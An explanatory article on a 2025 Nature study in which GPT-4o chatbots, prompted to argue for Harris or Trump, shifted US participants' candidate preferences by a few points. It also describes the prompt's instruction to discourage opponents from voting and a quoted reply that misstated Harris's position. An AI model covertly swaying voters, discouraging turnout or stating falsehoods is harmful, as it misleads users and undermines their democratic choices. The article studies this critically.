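# The 2024 US presidential election experiment on chatbot persuasion (Lin et al., Nature 2025)

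## What was known about changing votes before the 2024 experiment

In the months before the November 2024 US presidential election, eight researchers, with Gordon Pennycook and David Rand of Cornell University as corresponding authors, tested whether a chatbot can change people's minds about the candidates. They had 2,306 Americans exchange messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their candidate preference on a scale from 0 (strong Harris) to 100 (strong Trump). The conversations moved people towards the chatbot's candidate by roughly 2 to 3 points.

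*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reported the result in *Nature*, together with related experiments in Massachusetts, Canada and Poland. Two of the paper's referees, Vargiu and Nai (2025), called the effects "striking" in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The effects were two or three points out of a hundred, which is large compared with the near-zero effect political scientists had come to expect from attempts to change votes in a presidential race.

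### How such an experiment works

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on such models. Whoever runs a chatbot can steer it with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and the user normally does not see. In the 2024 experiment, the instructions included which candidate to promote.

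Random assignment means that chance decides which treatment each participant gets. If participants had picked their own chatbot, Trump supporters might have mostly chosen the pro-Trump one, and nobody could have separated the effect of the conversation from the opinions people brought to it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in traits that nobody measured, so a later difference between them is evidence of the conversations' effect.

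Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they collect the data, so that readers can tell a planned test from a pattern that somebody noticed later. Lin and colleagues, for instance, planned to analyse people's stated chance of voting separately for Harris supporters and Trump supporters. They label their analysis of which candidate people would vote for as exploratory.

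Every estimate from a sample would also differ a little with other participants. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. A wide interval means the estimate is imprecise. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

### Campaigns and their minimal effects

The idea that campaigns barely change votes goes back to election research of the 1940s and 1950s, but later scholars mostly rejected it. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) revived a strong version of the idea, using 49 field experiments, or studies of real campaigns contacting real voters. Forty were existing studies, mostly by other researchers. In most of these, voters were chosen at random to get a campaign's mail, phone calls, home visits or advertising,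 and the researchers then compared how contacted and uncontacted people voted or meant to vote. Kalla and Broockman pooled the results by type of election and by timing.

| Election and timing of contact | Average effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
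| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The best-known estimate, in the first row, amounts to about one persuaded voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading Kalla and Broockman allow. They also describe the effects of early contact and of primary campaigns as clear, which slightly overstates the evidence because both intervals include zero. Without one discordant study, the estimate for early contact rises to 3.16 points and its interval no longer includes zero. The ballot-measure result is the most certain of the positive ones.

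They explain that a campaign can either give voters new information or remind them of something they already know. By the last weeks of a general election, the news media have supplied most of the information voters care to keep, and both sides have drawn attention to their best points. Party labels also limit persuasion. Fewer Americans than in the past hold views that pull them towards the other party, so a new fact about a candidate usually gives people one more reason to vote as they already would. Campaigns have more room to persuade on ballot measures, which carry no party label, and early in the year, before competing messages arrive.

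Only eight earlier studies had tested personal contact near a general election, and their average effect, minus 2 points with a standard error of 1.7, was too imprecise to show whether it changed votes. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. Canvassers asked voters face to face which issue was most urgent to them and which candidate they preferred, then argued from the candidates' records on that issue. Lin and colleagues later had a chatbot do something similar. The average effect across the nine canvassing studies was zero.

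Kalla and Broockman did find exceptions, in which a campaign won votes because the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on identifying voters whom those positions might sway. The researchers also did not rule out that someone would devise better messages.

### What one advertisement does

Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on television and online advertising. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) added much more in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* by repeating the same experiment during the 2016 campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and Election Day, the polling firm YouGov supplied 1,000 or 2,000 American participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch either campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement, then gave them a short survey immediately afterward.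 In total, they tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

They measured vote intention and how favourably people saw the candidate whom the advertisement promoted or attacked, on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with the car-insurance group, the advertisements moved the favourability rating by 0.049 points in the direction their makers wanted (standard error 0.020, 95% interval about 0.01 to 0.09). Since the scale is four points long, that is about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Vote intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to 2.1, so the true effect could be zero.

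Comparing these figures with the chatbot result requires distinguishing points on a preference scale from percentage points of vote intention. A voter who drops from 80 to 77 on a preference scale has moved three points but still prefers Trump. A change of one percentage point in vote intention means that one person in a hundred has changed their answer about whom to vote for. Coppock and his co-authors expected favourability to be easier to move than vote intention.

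The repeated experiments gave little sign that the small average effects hid a few very persuasive advertisements or very persuadable groups. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and residents of battleground states responded much like everyone else. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching pattern. The estimated spread of true effects across experiments was 0.07 points in favourability and 2 percentage points in vote intention, too small for any of the experiments to have had a large effect.

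However, the study measured only the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. It did not measure the combined effect of all those advertisements or, because participants were surveyed immediately after viewing, how long the shift lasted. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a randomised field experiment on advertisements viewed more than 1.1 million times in total. They compared the Democratic share of the actual vote across precincts, the small districts in which Americans vote, and again found a small effect. They described an emerging consensus that persuasion in general elections is limited and fades quickly.

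### Why a dialogue might do better

An advertisement gives everyone the same message and cannot respond to objections. Two theories in psychology imply that these limits make it less persuasive. According to the first, a message persuades better when it is tailored to the recipient's characteristics and values. The second, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, holds that people who think an argument through, raising questions and counterarguments, can change their minds more and for longer than people who take it in passively. A chatbot can in principle tailor its message and respond to questions and counterarguments, cheaply and for any number of voters.

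Research on motivated reasoning suggests an opposing theory, in which people look for ways to dismiss unwelcome facts and a conversation gives them more opportunity to do so.

In early experiments, language models changed people's policy views without dialogue. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments run in November and December 2022 with 4,829 Americans, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Some participants read a model's argument for a policy, while a control group read a neutral text, for example on the history of skiing. On a scale from 0 to 100, the arguments raised support by 3.6 points for a public smoking ban and by 1.8 points for an assault weapons ban (95% interval 0.7 to 2.9). Messages written by ordinary people were about as effective. Because the messages concerned policies with no candidate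 named, these results are more comparable to the ballot-measure row in the table than to the presidential ones.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, put the case for dialogue to a direct test. They ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

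- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and politics;
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model drew out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind.

The researchers predicted that persuasion would increase in that order, but it did not. Compared with control groups, the treatments generally shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so any advantage of dialogue in this setting was probably smaller than that. If tailoring and interaction each added something, the direct conversation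 should have been the most persuasive treatment, because the model also had the participant's background information.

Argyle and colleagues are careful not to generalize too far from these findings. The exchanges lasted a few minutes at most, and the messages were tailored to people's demographic and political characteristics. A model might still be more persuasive if it answered a person's own stated reasons or had a longer conversation.

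Other evidence gave more support to tailoring. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, gender, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with those details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, there was no clear difference between GPT-4 and a human.

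The 64.4% figure makes the shift in opinion look larger than it was. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, people tended to finish the debate leaning further towards the side they had been told to defend, so the model was being compared with opponents who on average pushed people the wrong way. The tailored model's advantage was also not statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest, and a presidential election is that kind of topic.

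The most encouraging precedent came from three members of the 2024 team. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that answered with evidence. Their belief fell, even among those who had seemed entrenched, which is the opposite of what theories of motivated reasoning would predict. Later work by Costello and colleagues traced the effect to the facts and evidence in the chatbot's replies.

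All of these studies used models that newer ones have long since replaced, and they are best read as a record of the evidence researchers had in 2024. The conspiracy dialogues gave the team grounds for optimism, and the canvassing studies gave grounds for doubt. In the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues describe the conspiracy effects as "an order of magnitude larger" than those they found in the US presidential race, and as similar to those in Canada and Poland. These comparisons are not quite consistent, since the same replies put the Canadian and Polish effects at two to three times the American ones, and "a few times larger" is the safer reading. Lin and colleagues explain the gap much as Kalla and Broockman had explained the failure of canvassing. They say participants had probably already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat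 less about Harris, so additional facts had less effect.

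## How voters were recruited and the chatbots instructed

### The volunteers

Lin and colleagues recruited 1,137 people through CloudResearch Connect and 1,169 through Prolific, two websites that pay people to take part in surveys and studies. The sample contained 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Before the conversation, 1,259 participants favoured Harris and 1,047 favoured Trump. A large share gave a candidate preference score of exactly 0 or 100, which left them little room to move further towards their own candidate. At least half of each candidate's supporters also put their chance of voting at 100 out of 100.

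The conversations took place between August 22 and September 5, 2024, about a month after Joe Biden left the race. One pair of referees noticed that the manuscript gave the dates as August 22 to November 2. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* explains that the longer period includes the follow-up survey, which ran from October 4 to November 2. The timing of the conversations matters for comparisons with earlier research because they ended just as the last two months of the campaign began, when Kalla and Broockman found campaign contact least effective.

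Of the 2,457 people who answered all the opening questions, 151 (6%) did not finish the study. Dropout rates were about the same for both candidates' chatbots and across topics, and the remaining groups were well balanced on more than 20 traits measured beforehand. The software saved only complete conversations, so the researchers cannot tell when people left. A referee worried that those who stayed might be more receptive to chatbots. Equal dropout keeps the comparison between the two chatbots fair, but it does not show how the people who left would have responded.

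Another referee raised a larger concern, that people who sign up for paid online studies and then spend several minutes typing to a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than other voters, and that a real campaign also has to reach people who are distracted or cynical. Lin et al. accepted this and added to the article that people who opt in may show larger effects, and that getting a candidate's opponents to talk to a campaign chatbot would be a major challenge. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, quote an outside researcher, Ethan Porter of George Washington University, who also expects it to be "very hard to persuade people even to engage".

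The same referee asked how well the sample represented American voters. Lin et al. answered that other researchers often use these platforms, published the distributions of the sample's main traits, and pointed to their similar results in Canada and Poland. Those results make it unlikely that the effect was peculiar to one American sample. They are weaker evidence about voters who would ignore a campaign's chatbot, since the participants in all three countries had agreed to take part.

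### Four groups, none of them neutral

The experiment randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups of similar size. The groups differed in which candidate the chatbot promoted and whether the conversation was about a policy issue or a candidate's personal characteristic.

| Conversation focus | Pro-Harris AI | Pro-Trump AI |
|---|---|---|
| Policy issue | 590 | 573 |
| Personal characteristic | 584 | 559 |

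The researchers varied whether the chatbot argued about policy or character to find out which was more persuasive. Election scholars once studied this question closely but have lately paid it less attention. Participants in the policy groups chose the issue that mattered most to their vote from a list of 19, including the economy, abortion rights, immigration, taxation and leadership style, though the last fits poorly among policy issues. The others chose from 19 characteristics such as integrity, competence, charisma and humility.

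The researchers let people pick their own topic, and expected arguments about a voter's main concern to have the largest effect. In reply to the referees, they conceded that the opposite was possible, because people may already know most of the arguments about that concern, or may become more resistant when they think about it. They recommend an experiment that assigns topics at random, which could settle the question.

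Each participant then wrote two short answers. The first explained why the issue or characteristic mattered to them personally and to the election. The second described how they thought Harris and Trump differed on it and, for policy issues, why they agreed or disagreed with the candidates' positions. Participants next exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which took about eight minutes in all. Their first messages averaged about 32 words, and their messages in each later round were only a word or two shorter.

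No group in the presidential experiment had a neutral conversation. In the Massachusetts experiment, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for cats over dogs, which gave the researchers a baseline. The randomised comparison in the presidential experiment is between two chatbots arguing for opposing sides. It can show that the conversations had an effect and how far apart they left the two groups, but not how much of that difference each chatbot produced. The only evidence of each chatbot's separate effect is the change in participants' answers from before the conversation to after it. That change also includes the effect of anything else that shifts people's answers when they face the same question twice in a few minutes, such as a wish to seem open-minded.

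### What the researchers measured

Participants gave their candidate preference score and voting likelihood before and after the conversation. Both times they also said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The options included a third-party candidate and several kinds of not voting. At the end they rated how well the chatbot had answered their questions and how much they had learned.

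Vargiu and Nai, who signed their referee reports, objected that the preference scale forces a contrast between the candidates. A score of 80 might come from someone who dislikes Harris completely and mostly supports Trump, or from someone who supports Trump completely and has some sympathy for Harris. A score of 50 might mean equal support, equal dislike or indifference. They asked whether making people weigh the candidates against each other had inflated the effect.

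*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* defends the scale on the grounds that the chatbots were arguing for one of these two candidates over the other, so a direct contrast gave the cleanest measure. It adds that answers to the vote question, which forces no such contrast, moved to a similar degree. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on the scale, but weaker evidence that the scale did not inflate it, because the two measures are in different units. The scale also cannot show whether someone who moved towards Harris had come to like her more or Trump less.

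### The prompt and the three agents

The researchers steered existing commercial models with written instructions, which takes far less money and skill than training a model. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* incorrectly describes the AI as "trained to argue" for a candidate.

The system prompt cast the model as an "engaging and persuasive conversationalist" whose job was to explain why one candidate was better than the other. The researchers told it to be subtle, positive, respectful and fact-based, to use analogies and metaphors, to deal with concerns and counterarguments, and to keep its messages short. It was to begin by gently acknowledging the participant's views. The prompt also contained four facts about the participant:

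- the candidate they intended to vote for;
- their candidate preference score;
- their voting likelihood;
- the topic they had chosen.

The two written answers followed as the participant's first message, so the model could respond to the person's own stated reasons. Argyle and colleagues had not tested this kind of tailoring.

Vargiu and Nai asked whether it was surprising that the chatbots were polite and factual, since the researchers had told them to be. The researchers responded with a later test in Poland, where one version of the prompt gave no advice on how to persuade. That chatbot used much the same strategies, though it told fewer stories, and its effect was not significantly different (1.8 points smaller, with a 95% interval from 6.3 points smaller to 2.7 points larger). The evidence about strategies is more convincing than the evidence about persuasiveness, because the interval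 includes a loss of more than half of the Polish effect, which was about 10 points with the full instructions.

Three AI agents, language models that each had a fixed job, produced the replies. The first determined whether the conversation needed a web search. If it did, the second searched the internet and passed the results to the third, which wrote the message the participant saw. Otherwise the prompt went straight to the third. The researchers wanted the replies to be accurate and up to date, and a model relying only on older training text would have had little information about Harris's month-old campaign. The system combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with Perplexity, an AI search service. Everyone in the US experiment talked with this system, whereas the researchers randomly assigned participants in the Canadian and Polish experiments to different models.

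Lin and colleagues published the prompts and the numerical data. They withheld the agents' code and the full conversations because they feared that others could use them to train models for unethical persuasion, but they consider requests for them case by case.

### One participant's conversation

They published a single reply from the pro-Trump AI, in which most of these instructions are visible. The participant's own words are not public, but the reply shows that this person had chosen the Supreme Court and judicial appointments as the most important issue and had apparently written about term limits and age limits for judges. The participant must also have favoured Harris at the start, since the pro-Trump AI discouraged only Harris supporters from voting.

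The chatbot first acknowledged how much the issue mattered to the participant, then said it would explain why Trump might suit their concerns, "while also exploring why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". It named the three justices Trump had appointed and cited them as proof that he could shape the Court for decades.

The chatbot offered little on term limits, the participant's actual concern. It claimed that neither candidate had explicitly endorsed them, which was wrong about Harris, who had joined Biden's call for term limits in late July. It also suggested that a president so bold in his appointments might consider reform. Finally, it granted that Trump was polarising but argued that this showed he could make tough decisions. After the three rounds, the participant answered the preference scale and the voting questions again.

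One referee found it hard to picture how a chatbot would do the same with a personal characteristic, such as arguing that one candidate is more trustworthy. A conversation that Myers and Rosenbluth report suggests that it relied largely on facts about the candidates' records. Talking with a Trump supporter about trust, the pro-Harris AI brought up the Bureau of Children's Justice that Harris had created in California and the Trump Organization's $1.6 million fine for tax fraud. The supporter replied that Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy". The average shift was small, so such a change of heart was far from typical.

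### The instruction to discourage voting

Besides winning support for their candidate, the chatbots were instructed to influence turnout. They were to raise initial supporters' chance of voting by appealing to civic duty, and to lower the chance that initial opponents would vote. The prompt supplied arguments for not voting: voting takes time and effort although one vote will not change the outcome, abstaining can be a principled protest, and people who feel torn or poorly informed may act more responsibly by staying home.

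Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot that promoted one of the candidates. Whether it encouraged or discouraged voting depended on whether the participant initially supported that candidate. Because initial supporters and opponents received different treatments, any difference in their responses could be due to the voters themselves or to the chatbot's instructions.

Vargiu and Nai also objected that a Harris supporter talking with the pro-Trump AI heard both that Trump was the better choice and that voting was hardly worth the trouble, and that these messages could undercut each other. Lin et al. agreed. They explained in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that they had meant to imitate the most effective way of moving votes, but that the combination may have been counterproductive and may partly explain why the effects were smaller in the US than in Canada and Poland.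 In those two countries, the chatbots still encouraged their candidate's initial supporters to vote, but were told not to change how likely initial opponents were to vote. Since the countries also differed in their candidates and party systems, among other things, nobody can say how much the mixed message mattered.

### What participants were told

Accounts conflict on what participants knew beforehand. Lin and colleagues report telling them that they would talk with an advanced AI about topics from earlier in the survey, and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. The researchers asked participants to be open and honest, promised confidentiality, and described the AI as "neutral and non-judgemental", but did not name the model. According to the journal's press summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), however, participants "were aware that the AI would try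 to persuade them".

For the US experiment, the researchers' own account deserves more trust than the press summary because it describes the instructions in detail, while the summary covers three countries in a single sentence. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an article from Cornell University, supports the researchers' account by reporting that participants knew they were talking with an AI and received a full debriefing afterwards. In that debriefing, the researchers revealed that they had instructed the models to persuade, which they would have had little reason to do if everyone already knew. Many participants probably worked it out once the chatbot began praising one candidate, and the press summary may mean only that.

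The description could have affected the results, because people may be less wary of an adviser they believe is neutral. A campaign that openly labelled its chatbot might persuade fewer people. On a different question, the paper cites studies in which it made no significant difference whether people thought a persuasive message came from an AI or a human. Those studies did not compare a supposedly neutral source with an openly partisan one, so they don't rule out an effect from the description.

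The researchers also used the debriefing to warn participants about the limits of AI models and against treating the chatbot's messages as impartial advice. They called voting a crucial right and responsibility and pointed people to official election websites, reliable news sources and non-partisan fact-checkers. They debriefed everyone before the election so that the experiment would not affect real votes, but they do not make clear whether this happened before or after the follow-up survey. If it came before, any change still present in the follow-up had lasted despite the disclosure. Otherwise, some participants spent a month or more without knowing that the researchers had told the chatbot to sway them.

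MIT's research ethics committee classed the study as exempt, a category for research that does not need full review. Waldron mentions another safeguard. Random assignment sent people to both candidates' chatbots, so that the experiment would not shift opinion overall. This works only to the extent that the two chatbots were equally persuasive. It also does not protect an individual whom a chatbot talks out of voting, and the debriefing was the main protection against that risk. The chatbots did not measurably change how likely voters who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate said they were to vote, but the researchers could not have known that when they wrote the instruction.

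## How far the conversations moved voters

After the conversations, people who had talked with the pro-Trump AI were on average 2.88 points closer to Trump on the preference scale than people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI (95% interval 2.02 to 3.74). Random assignment supports this difference more directly than any other figure from the experiment. The two chatbots pushed people in opposite directions, so the difference combines both effects. If the chatbots worked equally well, each moved people by about 1.4 points.

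### The equation behind the result

Lin and colleagues obtained the figure from a linear regression, an equation that predicts each person's score after the conversation from what the researchers already knew about them. They had fixed its form in their preregistration. With the estimates filled in, it reads:

score after = 42.67 + 2.88 T + 40.94 B − 0.71 F + 0.77 TB + 0.93 TF − 0.12 BF − 0.11 TBF

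- T is 1 for people who met the pro-Trump AI and 0 for people who met the pro-Harris AI.
- B is the score before the conversation, counted in standard deviations (here roughly 40 points each) above or below the average.
- F is the conversation focus, about +1 for a policy issue and −1 for a personal characteristic.

B and F both average zero, so the number in front of T is the difference between arms for a participant with an average starting score. The product TB lets that difference vary with the participant's starting preference, and the product TF lets it vary with the focus of the conversation.

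The equation accounts for 93.8% of the variation in final scores, mostly because people ended up close to where they began. Adjusting for starting scores therefore makes the estimate of 2.88 far more precise. Without that adjustment, the interval around it would be about four times as wide and would include zero.

Vargiu and Nai thought the equation "a bit overstuffed" and asked for a simpler one without the conversation focus. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, the researchers kept the version they had preregistered. The choice hardly affects the main result, since they randomly assigned both each person's focus and their chatbot.

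### Policy and personality

The equation's published coefficients also imply a separate difference between arms for each focus, about 3.8 points for policy conversations (2.88 + 0.93) and 1.9 points for conversations about a personal characteristic (2.88 − 0.93). Halving these as before gives roughly 1.9 points and 1 point per chatbot.

Policy conversations therefore look about twice as persuasive as personality conversations, but the gap of 1.9 points has an interval from about 0.1 to 3.6, so the advantage could be large or close to zero. Because of this gap, the researchers dropped personality conversations from their Canadian and Polish experiments. They also found signs that some topics worked much better than others, but participants chose their own topics, so the effect of a topic is hard to separate from the kind of person who picks it.

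### Voters who started on the other side

The figures in most news reports are for voters who initially opposed the candidate the AI supported. According to Waldron, policy-focused chats with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and those with the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

Other accounts differ on the second figure. In Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, co-author Gabriela Czarnek gives 3.9 and 2.3, also for conversations about political issues. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* gives "almost four" and "more than two". One of the two lower figures may cover all conversations and the other only those about policy, but the published regression fits either. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway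 voters* reverses the directions, with Harris voters moving almost 4 points and Trump voters 2.3. This is probably a mistake, given the regression below.

People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate moved only slightly, partly because most of them started at or very near their candidate's end of the scale. Vargiu and Nai suggested leaving out people who could not move any further. The researchers offered to add that analysis, but preferred to report initial supporters and initially opposed voters separately.

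All these figures are changes from before to after the conversation, with no neutral conversation for comparison, so they can mislead when people start at the end of the scale. Someone who strongly favours Trump might click 100 one moment and 96 a few minutes later without having changed their mind, and nobody who starts at 100 can move higher to balance this out. A group of firm Trump supporters would therefore tend to drift a little towards Harris after a conversation about anything. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme first answers to give less extreme second ones.

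People who give an answer near one end of a scale tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them. Among Trump supporters, this drift makes the pro-Harris chatbot look more persuasive and the pro-Trump chatbot less so. Before-to-after changes can therefore exaggerate how much a chatbot persuades its candidate's opponents and hide its effect on the candidate's supporters. Lin and colleagues elsewhere cite this drift, known as regression to the mean, to explain why some Polish voters who had put their chance of voting at 100 gave a lower answer afterwards. In Canada, supporters of the Liberal candidate, Mark Carney, who began at 100 fell by 1.2 points after the pro-Carney chatbot urged them to vote, and the urging is unlikely to have caused the drop.

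Comparing Trump supporters with each other removes the drift, because it affects both arms alike. These supporters started roughly one standard deviation above the average, so the equation gives a difference between the two arms of about 3.7 points over all conversations (2.88 + 0.77, rounded up because they started slightly further out) and about 4.5 points for policy conversations. If the 3.9 points reported in the press are for policy conversations, the remaining 0.6 is how far Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI moved towards him.

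If drift alone would have moved Trump supporters one point towards Harris, the pro-Harris AI's real effect would be 2.9 points and the pro-Trump AI's 1.6, but the total would still be 4.5. The experiment therefore measures the total well but gives a poor estimate of each AI's share of it. Drift could explain some of the 3.9 points, but it is unlikely to explain all of them because people's two answers agreed so closely.

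The researchers cite the stronger response of initially opposed voters, compared with supporters, as evidence against motivated reasoning. Some of that difference comes from the scale, since a supporter who starts at 100 cannot move any higher.

Among Harris supporters, the same calculation gives a smaller difference between arms, about 2.2 points overall and 3.2 for policy. Science News's account, in which the pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters almost 4 points, is therefore hard to believe, because it would mean that those who talked with the pro-Harris AI also moved away from Harris. The coefficient for the difference between the two camps is 0.77, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.51, so Trump supporters probably responded more, but how much more is uncertain.

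### Who was easier to persuade

In reply to a referee, Lin and colleagues looked for other traits associated with larger effects. They used causal forests, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a sample into subgroups to find where the treatment had larger or smaller effects. They found no detectable differences by gender, education or race, and some evidence of smaller effects among older people. Across their experiments, effects were larger among people who trusted AI more and smaller among people more involved in politics, but remained significant even among the politically involved and those who distrusted AI.

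Scientific American likewise reports that people less informed about politics were the most persuadable. This fits the researchers' view that people who have already heard a lot respond less to new arguments, which Rand repeats in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. However, the researchers did not plan these analyses in advance and label them exploratory. The experiment also did not assign people's trust in AI or interest in politics, so other traits linked to these may explain the differences.

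The conversations could make people think slightly better of a candidate, but they had no detectable effect on how participants felt about Democrats or Republicans in general. Afterwards, the two arms differed by less than 0.01 points in their feelings toward Democrats and 0.3 points toward Republicans. Both intervals include zero and exclude a difference much above one point. Trust in AI did not differ between the arms either.

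### Chance of voting

The chatbots' appeals to their own candidate's supporters to vote seem to have worked. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump AI raised their stated chance of voting by 2.64 points (interval 1.72 to 3.55), and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris AI raised theirs by 2.37 (1.66 to 3.09). The chatbots were also instructed to discourage initially opposed voters from voting, but those voters did not lower their stated chance. They showed average increases of 0.41 and 0.23 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

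The table shows the differences between two groups of each candidate's supporters, those who talked with a chatbot that argued for their candidate and those who talked with one that argued for the opponent.

| Initial preference | All | Started below 100 | Started at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 2.21 | 4.02 | 0.80 |
| Harris supporters | 2.13 | 5.16 | 0.53 |

Most of the effect came from people who were not already certain to vote, as expected, since at least half of each candidate's supporters started at the maximum of 100. The split at 100 was post hoc, and the estimates for people below it are imprecise, with intervals from about 1 to 7 points for Trump supporters and 2 to 8 for Harris supporters.

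Nobody who started at 100 could go up, so a small positive difference in the last column means that those who talked to the opposing candidate's chatbot fell further than those who talked to their own candidate's. Either the opposing chatbot put off a few committed voters, or their own candidate's chatbot kept some from falling. The experiment's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. The averages for all initially opposed voters hide the pattern because people lower on the scale had room to rise.

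These are also stated intentions, given minutes after a conversation about the election. Someone who has just read an appeal to civic duty may give a higher number without becoming more likely to vote.

### Votes gained and people who switched

When asked whom they would vote for that day, the share choosing Harris was 3.06 percentage points higher among people who talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI (interval 1.75 to 4.37). The share choosing Trump was 2.22 points higher among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI (1.01 to 3.42). The two figures can differ because the question offered other options.

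Measured instead by before-to-after changes, support for Harris rose 2.13 percentage points among the 1,174 people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and support for Trump rose 1.41 points among the 1,132 who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. These gains amount to about 25 and 16 people. The gains did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters. The researchers suggest that the chatbots won over some opponents and got some reluctant supporters to commit to voting, which would mean both groups contributed to the gains, but this is an after-the-fact interpretation.

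One referee was unimpressed by people moving from 100 to 98 on the preference scale and asked how many had "actually switched across 50", the midpoint. The researchers agreed that the distinction was important and answered with the vote-choice results, but did not say how many people crossed the midpoint. Vote choice is arguably the better measure, since it concerns the decision itself. However, it does not show how many people switched candidates, because a gain for Harris might come from someone who had planned not to vote.

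The press report *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* states that the pro-Harris bot won over one in 21 non-supporters and the pro-Trump bot one in 35. These rates fit the researchers' figures. About half the sample did not plan to vote for Harris and about six in ten did not plan to vote for Trump, so the rates imply roughly 29 and 20 people won over. That is slightly more than the net gains of 25 and 16, so a few people must have moved the other way.

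Wilkins, in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*, combines the odds into "roughly one out of every 25 people" without saying that they exclude everyone already planning to vote for the chatbot's candidate. Some of the people who switched would also have changed their answer anyway, as undecided people do. Science News is more accurate in writing that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

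### Four times as persuasive as an advertisement?

The most widely repeated claim about the experiment is that the chatbot was about four times as persuasive as a political advertisement. Waldron applies it to the 3.9 points by which Trump supporters moved in policy conversations with the pro-Harris AI, and compares this with advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. This implies that an advertisement has an effect of about one point. Myers and Rosenbluth extend the claim to any brief conversation with a trained chatbot. Science in Poland also applies it to the 2.3 points, which would be little more than twice the effect of an advertisement.

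The comparison sets the chatbots' best result against an average for advertisements. The 3.9-point figure comes from one camp of voters, one of the two chatbots and apparently the more persuasive kind of conversation. It is also a before-to-after change, whereas Coppock and his co-authors used a neutral comparison group and averaged over viewers of every political leaning.

A fairer comparison includes everyone in the chatbot experiment and halves the difference between arms to estimate the effect of each chatbot. On preference, the effect was 1.4 points per chatbot, compared with about 1.2 for an advertisement's effect on favourability. On vote choice, it was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, compared with an imprecise estimate of 0.7 for an advertisement. By these measures, the effect of a conversation was between slightly larger and about twice as large as that of one advertisement. Each conversation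 took about eight minutes and required a willing participant.

Even this comparison is loose, because Coppock and his co-authors had people rate one candidate at a time, while participants in the chatbot experiment weighed the two against each other. An advertisement that improved only one candidate's rating might move that kind of scale by less than 1.2 points, which would make the chatbot's advantage larger. A reliable estimate of how many times larger the chatbot's effect is would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to a chatbot, an advertisement or neither, and asked them all the same questions.

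The researchers have compared their effects with those of political advertisements in quite different terms. Rand told Scientific American that the result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The data better support the wording that he and his colleagues drafted for the article's discussion in reply to a referee, which said their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional political advertisements, particularly in the US presidential race.

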